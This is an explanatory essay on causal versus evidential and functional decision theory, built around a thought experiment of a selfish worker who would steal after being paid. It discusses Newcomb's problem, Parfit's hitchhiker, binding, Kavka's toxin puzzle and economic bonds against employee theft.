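# Causal decision theory and the hiring problem: why a selfish agent who can steal after being paid may not be hired

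## The hiring case and the decision theories applied to it

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, call it "probably the most popular variant" of the idea that rational people maximise expected utility. The hiring problem is a thought experiment about a worker who follows CDT and cares only about her own gain. If an employer pays her in advance and leaves her among valuable goods, she does best by taking the goods and leaving. An employer who foresees this does not hire her, so she ends up poorer than an honest worker would.

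Decision theorists disagree about how much this counts against CDT. Some think the worker reasons correctly and loses out only because the employer can predict what the worker will do. Others think a theory of rational choice is flawed if its followers can foresee that their reasoning will keep them from being hired and still reason that way.

### The case and its numbers

If the employer hires the worker, he pays her a wage of 100 before she starts. Her work is worth 150 to him and costs her 40 in effort. She could instead steal goods worth 200 from him. If she works honestly, she ends with 100 − 40 = 60 and he ends with 150 − 100 = 50. If she steals, she keeps the wage and does no work, so she ends with 100 + 200 = 300 and he ends with −300. If he does not hire her, both get 0.

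| Outcome | Worker | Employer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hire, then honest work | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Hire, then theft | 300 | −300 | 0 |

Theft only moves 300 from one person to the other, so the only new value comes from honest work, which creates 110 (the value of the work minus the effort it takes).

The figures are utilities, which measure how much each outcome matters to the person concerned, so they already account for any dislike of risk. The two people deal with each other only once. Nobody punishes the theft, word of it does not spread, and the worker feels no guilt about it. The case needs both the assumption that she is selfish, which is about what she wants, and the assumption that she follows CDT, which is about how she chooses, whatever she wants.

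The setting is familiar to economists. *Unit 6 The firm and its employees*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook, calls the employer a "principal" and the worker an "agent", and their interests conflict over how hard the agent works. A contract that specified effort would not help the principal, because no court could enforce it. The chapter gives the example of a judge who has to decide whether a waiter smiled enough to earn his wages. The hiring case extends this lack of enforcement from slack work to theft. This is less realistic, since courts do deal with thieves, but it isolates the question of what a worker does when only her own reasoning can stop her from stealing.

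### Expected utility, and two ways of reckoning it

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability of the state of the world that would produce it. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), where a is the act and s runs over the possible states. A bet on a fair coin that wins 100 on heads and loses 40 on tails has an expected utility of 50 − 20 = 30.

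This formula goes wrong if the states depend on the act. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She writes down two states, passing and not passing, and finds that in each she is better off not having studied, since she has had more fun. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of whether she studies, when studying makes it more likely.

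Everyone agrees that her table needs repair. Decision theorists disagree about which kind of dependence between act and state should count.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen, given all one knows. Its followers replace P(s) with P(s | a), the probability of the state given the act, so any correlation between act and state counts, whatever its source. Followers of CDT consider only what an act causes. They describe the states so that no act affects which one holds, and they give each state the same probability for every act.

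The two methods agree for the student, because studying is both a cause of passing and a sign of it. They differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Suppose smoking were harmless, and a lesion caused both the urge to smoke and a later cancer. Someone who uses P(s | a) may treat smoking as evidence that she has the lesion, and so abstain. A follower of CDT who enjoys smoking will smoke, because smoking does not affect whether she has the lesion.

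J. Dmitri Gallow describes the contrast as improving the world you find yourself in versus giving yourself good news about it. Causal theorists accuse their rivals of "managing the news". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good."

### Solving the case from the end

Backward induction means solving a sequence of choices by working out the last one first. Here the employer moves first and the worker second, so the reasoning starts with the worker's choice.

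Once she has been hired and paid, nothing she does can undo the hire, so as a follower of CDT she holds it fixed and compares the effects of her two acts. Working leaves her with 60 and stealing leaves her with 300, so she steals. The wage doesn't affect the comparison, because she keeps it either way. The difference of 240 consists of 200 in goods and 40 in effort saved. Raising the advance wage to 140 would not change that difference, and the employer would lose more if she stole. If the employer locked up the goods, she would walk out with the wage, because that would leave her with 100 rather than the 60 she would get by working.

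The employer knows what she wants and how she chooses, so he can make the same comparison and predict her choice. Hiring her would bring him −300 and turning her away would bring him 0, so he turns her away. Both end with nothing, though both would have preferred the honest arrangement, with payoffs of 60 and 50.

If the employer can perfectly predict what applicants would do, no selfish follower of CDT is hired. The employer rejects her because she would steal the goods if hired, so the theft never takes place.

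The hiring case resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to introduce the subject. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated people each do better if both cooperate than if neither does, yet each gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In the hiring case, only the worker has that incentive. The employer doesn't want to exploit anyone and would gladly hire a worker he expected to be honest. Game theorists call this kind of interaction a trust game.

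Promising to work would not change her payoffs of 300 for stealing and 60 for working, so she would still steal after being paid. She can work this out during the interview, which makes her promise a lie, and an employer who can detect lies would not be persuaded by it. An employer who cannot detect lies would also have little reason to trust it. Honest and dishonest applicants would all make the same promise, since they lose nothing by making it and the job is worth 60 to an honest applicant and 300 to a dishonest one.

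### How confident the employer must be

So far the employer has known exactly whom he is dealing with. More often he has only some degree of confidence. Let p be the probability he gives to this applicant's working honestly if he hires her. Hiring is then worth

50p − 300(1 − p) = 350p − 300

to him, and this is more than 0 only if p is greater than 300/350, or 6/7, about 86 per cent. Six honest workers at 50 apiece exactly pay for one thief. At 80 per cent confidence he expects to lose 20 by hiring, and at 90 per cent he expects to gain 15.

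The threshold is the loss from theft divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from honest work. It falls when there is less to steal. If the goods are worth 50 instead of 200, the employer risks 150 to gain 50 and needs confidence above 3/4. If there is nothing to take except the wage, he still needs confidence above 2/3.

The employer's decision depends on how confident he is in the applicant after learning whatever he can about her. How much employers can in fact learn is a separate question. If he can learn nothing, and more than six applicants in seven are honest, he hires them all, including the selfish follower of CDT, who leaves with 300. She loses the job because of her theory only if the employer can identify her, or if people like her are so common that he refuses everyone.

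### Why an evidential worker steals too

One might expect a follower of EDT to do better here. Working honestly is correlated with being hired, at least where employers are good judges, and followers of EDT can take that correlation into account even though working honestly doesn't cause them to be hired.

But by the time she chooses, the worker already knows that she has the job, so the probability that the employer has hired her is 1 whether she steals or works. The news that she had stolen would be worth 300 to her, and the news that she had worked would be worth 60. An evidential worker therefore steals, and an employer who foresees this turns her away, just as he does the causal worker. The correlation between working and being hired is real, and it might be strong across a large pool of applicants, but it can guide an applicant's expectations only until she learns the employer's decision.

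The theories give different recommendations in a slightly modified case. The employer decides whether to hire the applicant and seals his decision in an envelope. Before anyone opens it, the applicant must give an irrevocable instruction about what she will do if she is hired.

An evidential worker now compares 60 × P(yes | she instructs "work") with 300 × P(yes | she instructs "steal"). She chooses work if a yes is more than five times as likely given "work" as given "steal", which it will be if the employer is a good enough judge. A causal worker reasons that her instruction cannot change what is in the envelope. If h is the probability of a yes, she compares 60h with 300h and chooses theft for any h above zero.

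CDT and EDT give different answers when the envelope is sealed and the same answer when it is open. The hiring case is the open version, so it is a poor argument for preferring EDT to CDT, although critics of CDT often bring up such cases. Keeping the worker honest after she is hired requires changing what she wants, restricting what she can do, or having her judge something other than the single act in front of her, such as her policy across situations.

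### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

The sealed version is a form of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969. *Decision Theories*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, describes it with the usual amounts. Omega, an alien who is very good at predicting, offers someone two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that they would take both.

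Suppose Omega is right 99 per cent of the time. An evidential chooser expects $990,000 from taking the opaque box alone and $11,000 from taking both, which is the sure $1,000 plus a 1 per cent chance of the million, so she takes only the opaque box. A causal chooser reasons that the money is already in the opaque box or already absent. In either case, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so she takes both and usually gets $1,000.

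In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are clear. Omega puts in the million only if it predicts that the person, on seeing it there, would leave the $1,000 behind. Someone who sees the million can take both boxes and get $1,001,000, or leave the $1,000 and get $1,000,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of functional decision theory (FDT), Schwarz works out that a follower of CDT takes both boxes. A follower of EDT does too, because she can already see the contents and her choice gives her no further evidence about them. People who would take both boxes rarely see the million. A follower of FDT chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it, so she leaves the $1,000 behind.

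Getting the job corresponds to seeing the million. In both cases the agent knows that someone has already acted on a favourable forecast, and can still take an extra gain. Rejection differs a little from finding the box empty, because a person with an empty box can still take the $1,000, while a rejected applicant has nothing left to decide. A larger difference is the relative size of the extra gain. In Newcomb's problem it is a thousandth of the reward for being trusted, while in the hiring case it is four times the reward (240 against 60).

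The hitchhiker case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night. He offers the only other driver nearby, a stranger, a large reward to take him home. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. The driver can tell, and she leaves him in the desert.

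Of the three older problems, this one is the closest to the hiring case. In both, one person must trust the other first and cannot take that trust back, and the other then chooses whether to repay it. A traveller who has arrived safely and a worker who has been let in both know that they have already been trusted, so CDT and EDT again agree, this time on keeping the money. The driver and the employer also each have their own reason to predict what the other person will do, whereas Omega's motives play no part in Newcomb's problem. The main differences are that the traveller fails to pay what he owes, while the worker takes what belongs to someone else, and that the traveller may lose his life, while the worker loses 60.

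| Case | What the agent knows when choosing | CDT | EDT | What the predictor stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Not whether the million is there | Take both boxes | Take one box | Nothing specified |
| Transparent version | That the million is there | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Nothing specified |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | That the driver has brought him home | Do not pay | Do not pay | The reward, or a wasted trip |
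| Hiring case | That the employer has hired her | Steal | Steal | A gain of 50 or a loss of 300 |

### Where the case comes from

The worry is much older than decision theory. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who claims that there is no such thing as justice, and that breaking an agreement is reasonable whenever it benefits the person who breaks it. Hobbes sets aside agreements in which neither side has any security, but the cases he considers include one where the other party has already performed, as the employer has once the worker is paid. Part of his reply is that people who form a society for their own protection would admit a man who openly reasons like the Foole only by mistake. The selfish follower of CDT likewise gets the job only if the employer misjudges her.

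In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each could save his harvest with the other's help. The farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help in return once his neighbour's crop is in, so he does not offer any. His reasoning is in effect backward induction. Like the employer and the worker, both farmers lose out, and their harvests are lost "for want of mutual confidence and security".

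Parfit's use of the hitchhiker was closer to the modern dispute. He was discussing the theory that each person has most reason to do whatever will be best for himself. In the stranded driver's case, never acting against his own interest is bad for the driver himself.

The version with a hired worker and a theft has no established author. By mid-2026 people were using a form of it in an online argument about functional decision theory. The payoffs given above are only illustrative and were not part of that form. One participant, answering as a follower of CDT, accepted that such a person would steal once inside the house and that the owner would want to prevent it. But the participant questioned the setup, which lets a worker adopt a new decision theory before the interview but does not let her bind herself against theft in any other way.

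## The causal view

Defenders of CDT accept that the selfish worker would steal and that this keeps her from being hired, but they deny that her reasoning contains a mistake. They hold that stealing is the rational act for her once she has the job, and that an employer's refusal to hire people like her is no evidence to the contrary. They add that a follower of CDT can improve her position by changing herself before she applies.

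### Theft after the hire

When the worker decides whether to steal, she has already been hired. The employer may have thought she was honest, been careless, or even expected a theft and hired her anyway. Stealing leaves her better off by 240 in each case, so she does not need to know what he predicted. A friend who cared only about her interests and knew exactly how the employer had made his decision would also advise her to steal.

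A critic may answer that the agent would not have been hired if the employer could tell that she reasons like this. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers the same answer in a case of blackmail. A man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and a single payment of $1 will keep the blackmailer quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the man is certain that nothing like this will happen to him again. A follower of FDT refuses to pay, because blackmailers tend to leave such people alone. Schwarz replies that the blackmailer has already approached this man, so the man can no longer choose to escape his attention. He concedes that the two sides' judgements conflict and that neither side can prove its own from neutral premises.

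*Functional Decision Theory*, a 2026 blog post criticizing the theory of that name, describes a more gruesome case. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9 per cent of the time wakes only the people he predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. Thirty years on, someone deciding whether to cut off her leg is already awake and knows it, so cutting it off cannot make it any likelier that she woke up. Likewise, nothing the worker does after being hired can affect whether the employer hired her.

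Many people who find the leg case obvious will still resist calling theft rational. Some of that reluctance is probably moral. "Rational" here means effective in serving the agent's own aims, and the case stipulates that this agent's only aim is her own gain. The causal theorist can agree that theft is wrong and that the worker is a bad person, and still think she has picked the best means to what she wants. A follower of CDT who cared enough about the employer would do the work.

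An applicant can lose the job without having chosen badly. If nothing she could have done would have got her hired, her rejection doesn't show that she should have chosen differently. Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimum. People would be better off below that minimum, but this would not make poor reasoning good. On the causal view, the employer is like the demon, though without the malice, because he rewards a trait that the selfish follower of CDT happens to lack.

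The comparison with the demon is not quite fair to the critic. The demon punishes people for how they think, whatever they go on to do, while the employer cares only about whether the worker will steal his goods. A reader made roughly this objection in a comment on Chappell's post. It weakens the analogy, because the worker loses the job over an act she really would perform, but it doesn't affect the argument that stealing is best for her when the time comes.

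Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed FDT with Nate Soares, makes a related complaint, which Chappell quotes. Yudkowsky holds that a rational person never ends up envying someone else's mere choices, and that a person who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem envies the choice of a person who takes one. Chappell thinks this misdescribes the envy, because the two-boxer would like to have had the one-boxer's disposition when the predictor examined her, and then to take both boxes anyway. The rejected applicant is in the same position. She envies the honest worker for being hired, and if she had the job she would prefer 300 to the honest worker's 60.

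### Rational irrationality

Parfit saw nothing odd in saying that honest work is irrational for her, even if a disposition to work honestly would have got her the job. He called cases of this kind "rational irrationality". In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, an essay he completed in 1994, he was answering the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in our interest to have. Parfit thought that a disposition can be good for us, and rational to give ourselves, even though acting on it is irrational.

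In one of Parfit's examples, two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide his dispositions from the other. One has become a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when doing so harms him, and he aims to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other man can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and he does. Then the first man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit says that it was rational for the other man to become a threat-ignorer, but that it would be irrational for him to ignore this threat, since he knows that he will die if he does. In a later version, the disposition has already saved the man's life once, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Parfit sees no reason for him to die for a coconut merely because the disposition was useful in the past.

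In the island case, the deterrent has failed. If it had worked, the man would never have had to act on his disposition, whereas an honest worker does have to act on hers, because she is hired to do the work. Another of Parfit's examples, Schelling's Case, is closer to the hiring problem in this respect.

A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is risky too, since the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. Threatening him is now pointless, and he can't call the police, so the robber has less reason to hurt anyone. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. Gauthier objected that these acts are useful, because they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit therefore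 adds that the robber watched him take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, the irrational acts achieve nothing, but taking the drug was still a good idea.

In the hiring case, becoming honest corresponds to taking the drug, and doing the work corresponds to burning the manuscripts. The employer hires the applicant for what he can see in her at the interview, and her later work plays no part in getting her the job. Becoming honest gets her 60 instead of 0, while working once she is hired gets her 60 instead of 300. Parfit calls such acts "unwelcome side-effects" of a good policy. One can consistently accept the policy, knowing that the acts will follow, and still call them irrational.

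The analogy is weak in one respect, because burning manuscripts that one wants to preserve is crazy by anyone's standards, whereas doing a day's work for a day's pay is not. Parfit grants that the view he is attacking has some appeal for promises. He responds by considering promises that a person could "secretly and swiftly break". Being trustworthy helps her while she is negotiating the agreement, but once the other party has done his share, she would do better to lose that disposition, if only for long enough to break her word. The worker reaches that point as soon as she has her wage and is alone with the goods. She and the employer deal with each other only once and word does not spread, so her honesty could not help her make any further agreements.

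Parfit also denies that a theory of self-interest implies that people should always be opportunists. Acquiring a disposition is itself an act, and it may be the most profitable one available. By the standard of self-interest, a woman who could make herself trustworthy before a valuable negotiation but doesn't has already acted irrationally, and if she does make herself trustworthy, she will act irrationally later. Parfit accepts that in such cases nobody can be rational by this standard at every step, and he says that the theory then favours acquiring the disposition. The payoffs in the hiring case support his view, because stealing is worth an extra 240 only to someone who has the job, and an applicant who remains ready to steal doesn't get it.

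### Binding before the application

The causal theorist can therefore advise the applicant to bind herself to do the work before the employer assesses her. He will then see that she will do it and hire her, so she will get 60 instead of the 0 she gets if she stays as she is. A follower of CDT counts the job in favour of binding herself because the binding affects what the employer finds and so causes him to hire her. She will bind herself if the resulting loss is below 60. If she loses the equivalent of 25 in time or discomfort, for example, she still comes out 35 ahead.

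To be hired, the agent has to bind herself to doing the work. A firm resolve never to steal the employer's goods would not be enough, because she would still take the wage and leave without working, as she would if he locked the goods up. He would foresee that and turn her away.

| What she does before applying | What a perceptive employer does | What she ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Turns her away | 0 |
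| Binds herself only against taking the goods | Turns her away, since she would leave with the wage | 0 |
| Binds herself to work, at a cost of 25 | Hires her | 35 |
| Pretends to have bound herself | Sees through it and turns her away | 0 |

The pretence fails only because this employer is perceptive. As Parfit points out, it would be most profitable to look trustworthy while remaining self-interested, and a pretender who fooled the employer would collect 300. Let b be the chance that he hires her if she binds herself, and u the chance if she does not. Ignoring the cost of binding, she does better to bind herself if 60b is more than 300u, that is, if binding makes her more than five times as likely to get the job. With b at 90 per cent and u at 10 per cent, she expects 54 from binding and 30 from staying free. If u rises to 20 per cent, she expects 60 from staying free and has no reason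 to bind herself. The evidential worker with the sealed envelope used the same five-to-one ratio, but she applied it to what her instruction revealed about a decision already made, whereas the causal applicant applies it to how binding would affect the employer's decision.

Theorists disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who expects to face the problem, and who can commit herself to taking one box before the prediction, should do so. The term "binding" comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who argued in 2004 that an ideally rational agent needs the capacity to bind herself. Schwarz has some sympathy with them, observing that game theory is full of rational people who end up badly off because they cannot make credible threats or assurances. The applicant is in this position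 because she cannot credibly assure the employer that she will work.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the same point to criticise CDT. A traveller stranded in the desert who follows CDT would visibly commit himself to paying the driver if he could, and would accept a penalty to have fewer options. A traveller who follows FDT simply pays when he reaches town, so he needs no commitment and avoids the penalty. The penalty is a real disadvantage, though for the applicant it is only the 25, or whatever the binding costs. It is not so strange for her to want fewer options, because the option of stealing is of no use to her if nobody will hire her while she has it.

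### The argument from equal treatment

One participant in the mid-2026 argument questioned the setup of the hiring case in a comment on *Functional Decision Theory*. If the worker decides to follow FDT before the owner decides whether to hire her, her decision will cause her not to steal. Deciding to follow FDT is therefore a way of binding herself, and the commenter asked why the case should allow it but forbid other ways.

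Both answers to this question are a problem for the critic. If people can bind themselves by a mental act, an applicant who follows CDT will do so before the interview, get the job and end with about 60. If they cannot, she cannot become a follower of FDT by deciding to be one, so advising her to try is useless. Either way, an applicant who is wondering how to change herself gets no more from FDT than from another equally easy way of binding herself to work.

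*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* gives the commenter some support, even though it is friendly to FDT. The post invites readers to make a "great commitment" now to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. It argues that anyone who does this has effectively become a follower of FDT. On this account, adopting FDT is a very broad form of binding that covers blackmail and desert rescues as well as jobs, while the applicant needs only the part that covers employers.

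A defender of FDT can reply that nobody has to convert. The comparison could be between two applicants, one who has reasoned by CDT all her life and one who has always reasoned by FDT. The FDT applicant doesn't need to bind herself, because she thinks doing the work is rational and will do it when the time comes. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* stresses this and adds that she doesn't even need an opportunity to commit herself beforehand. The commenter's argument doesn't undermine that comparison. It shows that a causal applicant with time to prepare and some control over her own mind can do about as well, and that a description of the case should specify if she has neither.

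### Kavka's toxin puzzle

All this assumes that the applicant can bind herself by thinking. The philosopher Gregory Kavka questioned this in "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983), which grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, and she is free to change her mind after she is paid.

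Drinking the toxin never benefits her, since by the afternoon she either has the money or does not, and she can work this out tonight. Kavka concluded that a rational person would know she was not going to drink it, and so could not intend to. If she values the million at 100 and a day's illness at −10, her position looks much like the applicant's.

| | Toxin puzzle | Hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Forms the intention and carries it out | 90 | 60 |
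| Forms the intention and then drops it | 100 | 300 |
| Never forms the intention | 0 | 0 |

The employer plays the role of Kavka's billionaire, paying for a sincere intention to work. But the applicant knows that once she is hired, she would gain 240 by dropping that intention. If Kavka is right, she cannot form it, however much she would gain by doing so, and a perceptive employer will notice that it is missing. Her temptation is also much greater than that of Kavka's subject, who would drop the intention to save a tenth of the prize, whereas the applicant would gain four times what honest work brings her.

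The puzzle is a serious obstacle for an applicant who hopes simply to resolve, on the morning of the interview, to be honest. It is less of an obstacle to binding in general, because some ways of changing oneself do not depend on forming an intention to be honest. Parfit thinks it implausible that we could never acquire a disposition to do what we consider irrational, and he gives the man who takes the drug as a counterexample. He allows that acquiring such a disposition may be harder and may require indirect methods such as drugs or hypnosis, which have disadvantages. In the hiring case, the applicant should count those disadvantages against binding, but accept them as long as they total less than 60.

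Someone might also become honest by a more ordinary method, which is practice. DiGiovanni, in *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*, discusses a nervous job candidate who acts boldly at first in order to become more confident. A reader, Chris Leong, objected that trying to cultivate a habit is not the same as being that kind of person. This matters if the employer can tell the two apart, though a fully formed habit may leave nothing to detect. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* gives an everyday example of commitment. People tell themselves in the evening to get up early, and this makes them do it even when they don't feel like it in the morning. That is some evidence that people can bind themselves, but weak evidence about a worker who is alone with goods worth 200. Getting up early usually still has some benefit in the morning, and staying in bed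 is rarely five times as good, as theft is here. The post leaves it as an empirical question how far people could keep such a commitment when the stakes are very high.

Kavka's puzzle also applies to the plan of deciding to follow FDT. Suppose the applicant believes that CDT is correct and wants to adopt FDT only to get the job. She can foresee that she will have no use for it once she is hired. Believing that honest work was rational would make it easier for her to intend it. But as Parfit notes about Gauthier's similar view, it is not easy to acquire a belief when the only reason to acquire it is that it would be useful. This applicant faces that difficulty, although someone persuaded by the arguments for FDT would not. The commenter therefore seems right that she should be allowed either both kinds of binding or neither.

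### Whether the bound worker still follows CDT

Suppose that the binding succeeds and the employer hires her. Once alone with the goods, she does the work, even though stealing would still gain her more (300 rather than 60). One might object that she can no longer be following CDT, because a follower of CDT considers only the effects of the acts open to her, whereas the binding she made last week has settled what she does.

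DiGiovanni rejects this objection in discussing Soares's example of the nervous candidate. Soares argued that a candidate who commits to being bold must then use something other than causal reasoning during the interview. DiGiovanni answers that the commitment leaves the candidate fewer options in the interview. If he can no longer be timid, being bold does not violate CDT. Schwarz goes further and holds that a bound agent makes no decision at all, because her earlier self has turned her into an automaton that carries out a plan. On his view, an agent can't rationally decide to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but a rational agent might still end up taking one.

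Parfit's essay contains a reason to doubt this. He holds that a person could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters for rationality, if only her own desires or dispositions stopped her. In this sense, a worker who cannot bring herself to steal could still have stolen. Her honest work would then be an act like any other, and irrational by the standard of self-interest. DiGiovanni and Schwarz avoid calling the work irrational by denying that theft is still an option or that she chooses at all. Parfit is content to call it irrational and say that it was worth it. The disagreement makes no practical difference to the employer or the worker, since the work gets done and the worker ends up with 60 either way.

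The binding might instead have changed how she reasons, so that she still sees theft as an option but now thinks it is the wrong one. In that case she really has stopped following CDT, for reasons that CDT itself supplied. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a paper on how artificial agents should make decisions, notes that philosophers call a theory "unstable under reflection", or "not self-recommending", if it gives its followers reason to abandon it.

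Critics treat the instability as a defect. The causal theorist can answer that a theory of which acts are best need not also be a procedure for making decisions. DiGiovanni compares causal decision theory with consequentialism in ethics, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He thinks someone who follows strict rules because doing so has the best consequences is still a consequentialist. If so, a worker who gives up causal reasoning because of its effects has not refuted causal decision theory.

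### Predictions made before the binding

CDT recommends binding only when binding can affect what the predictor does. Suppose a testing firm examined the applicant a year ago and drew up a profile so detailed that an employer can work out from it what she would do today, including whether she would bind herself. The employer will decide from the profile alone. She learns this now and considers binding herself to work. If the profile gets her the job, she will end up with 60 if she binds herself and 300 if she doesn't. If it doesn't get her the job, she gets 0 either way. Binding herself can only cost her money, so she doesn't do it. The employer can work that out from the profile, so he turns her away.

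*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* states that a CDT agent able to rewrite its own decision procedure will change it to do well in problems that begin after the change, but will still do badly in those that began before. The paper's example is an agent about to face a copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each of them 2 and mutual defection gives each of them 1. Before the copying, the agent binds itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the binding and both will get 2. If it considers the matter only after the copying, it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own and doesn't bind itself. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1.

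A harsher example in the paper is Retro Blackmail. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million to stop it. He will release it only if studying the code makes him confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this and, before he decides, has a chance to make itself unable to pay. Reasoning causally, it declines, because nothing it does now can change the code he is studying. If he concludes from that code that the system would bind itself, he won't release the virus, whatever the system actually does. Otherwise he will release it, and the system is better off paying $100 million than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this reasoning, so he releases the virus.

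The causal theorist can defend the system in the same way she defends the thief. The system could no more control its old code than the worker could control having been hired, so anyone who accepts one defence should accept the other. In the ordinary hiring case, a causal theorist could say that theft is rational but that a sensible applicant will have bound herself in advance never to steal. Binding doesn't help against a predictor who relies on old information, so an applicant who follows CDT gets nothing, and CDT gives her no way to avoid this.

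How much this matters depends on how much predictors can learn from the past. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that it hardly matters for humans, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail to tell who would later commit themselves. That seems right for school reports and old references, which record what someone was like but give little evidence of whether she would later decide to change. It matters more for a program whose code other people have copied. An employer who interviews the applicant as well as reading her file also gives her a new reason to commit herself, provided he can notice the change and will act on it.

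The obvious remedy is to bind oneself before anyone has collected any information and before one knows which predictors one will meet. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorses this for Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz is not convinced. He describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box only if she has worked out that the person would take both boxes in the original problem. A transparent box beside it holds $1,000, and everyone sensibly takes both boxes. People who had bound themselves to take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and the rest leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks this case is no more far-fetched than Newcomb's problem, and that one therefore can't say which disposition would be more profitable without knowing more about the world.

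In the hiring case, the agent knows more about the world. The counterpart of Schwarz's demon would be a gang that recruits only people who would rob an honest employer. If a place in the gang were also worth 60 to her, she would benefit from binding herself early to be honest as long as she was more likely to meet an honest employer than a gang. Most job seekers are, so a follower of CDT who realizes this early enough has a reason to make herself honest before anyone starts gathering information about her.

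## The view that incentives or conscience solve the problem

Economists usually propose changing what the worker stands to lose rather than how she reasons. A follower of CDT considers every effect of stealing, so she will do the work if she would lose more by stealing than she would gain.

In the hiring case, stealing leaves her 240 better off than working. Let p be the probability that the employer discovers a theft and traces it to her. She stays honest if

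p × (bond + penalty + lost future earnings) + guilt > 240.

The bond is money she forfeits, and the penalty is whatever a court or the employer then does to her. Guilt is outside the bracket because she feels it whether or not anyone finds out. In the hiring case, everything on the left is zero. Economists would say few real jobs are like this.

### Bonds and penalties

Suppose she gives the employer a deposit before she starts, and he returns it if she does the work. If he always discovers theft, any deposit above 240 is enough to stop her from stealing. With a deposit of 250, she would end with 50 by stealing and 60 by working.

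A penalty F works in the same way if pF, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds 240. F must be above 480 if the employer catches half of all thieves, and above 2,400 if he catches one in ten.

Since only the product matters, it looks cheapest to check rarely and punish severely. Gary Becker made this point about crime in general in 1968, and *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) applies it to theft at work. In the paper's simplest model, the firm chooses a wage, a bond and how much to spend on watching its workers. It does best to pay only what they could earn elsewhere, spend nothing on watching, and demand a bond at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the small chance of catching a cheat without watching. If that chance were one in a hundred, our worker would have to post a bond of 24,000.

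In practice, firms pay for a great deal of monitoring that a large enough bond would make unnecessary, though the figures here are old. Dickens and colleagues cite 1983 survey data in which about 7 per cent of private-sector workers in the United States, outside farming, were supervisors or inspectors. The Bank of America had 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor 3,500 employees in its credit card division. Even so, estimates of employee theft from American businesses ran from $15 billion to $56 billion a year. Explicit up-front bonds are rare, as *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* also notes.

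### Bonds and delayed pay tempt the employer

A worker may lack the money for a bond. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, think the more fundamental problem is that the firm gains by claiming that she cheated and keeping the bond. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, because they find it even harder than the employer does to observe what she did.

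Delaying the wage has the same drawback, and in this case it wouldn't stop her from stealing. If the employer pays the 100 only when the work is done, she can still leave without her wage and take goods worth 200, which is more than the 60 she would get by working. A delayed wage would have to exceed 240 to keep her honest, and her work is worth only 150 to him. Delay helps if he also locks up the goods, because then she gets nothing by leaving early, but he can still refuse to pay once she has finished.

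The table assumes that the employer always notices a theft and that no outsider can tell who is lying.

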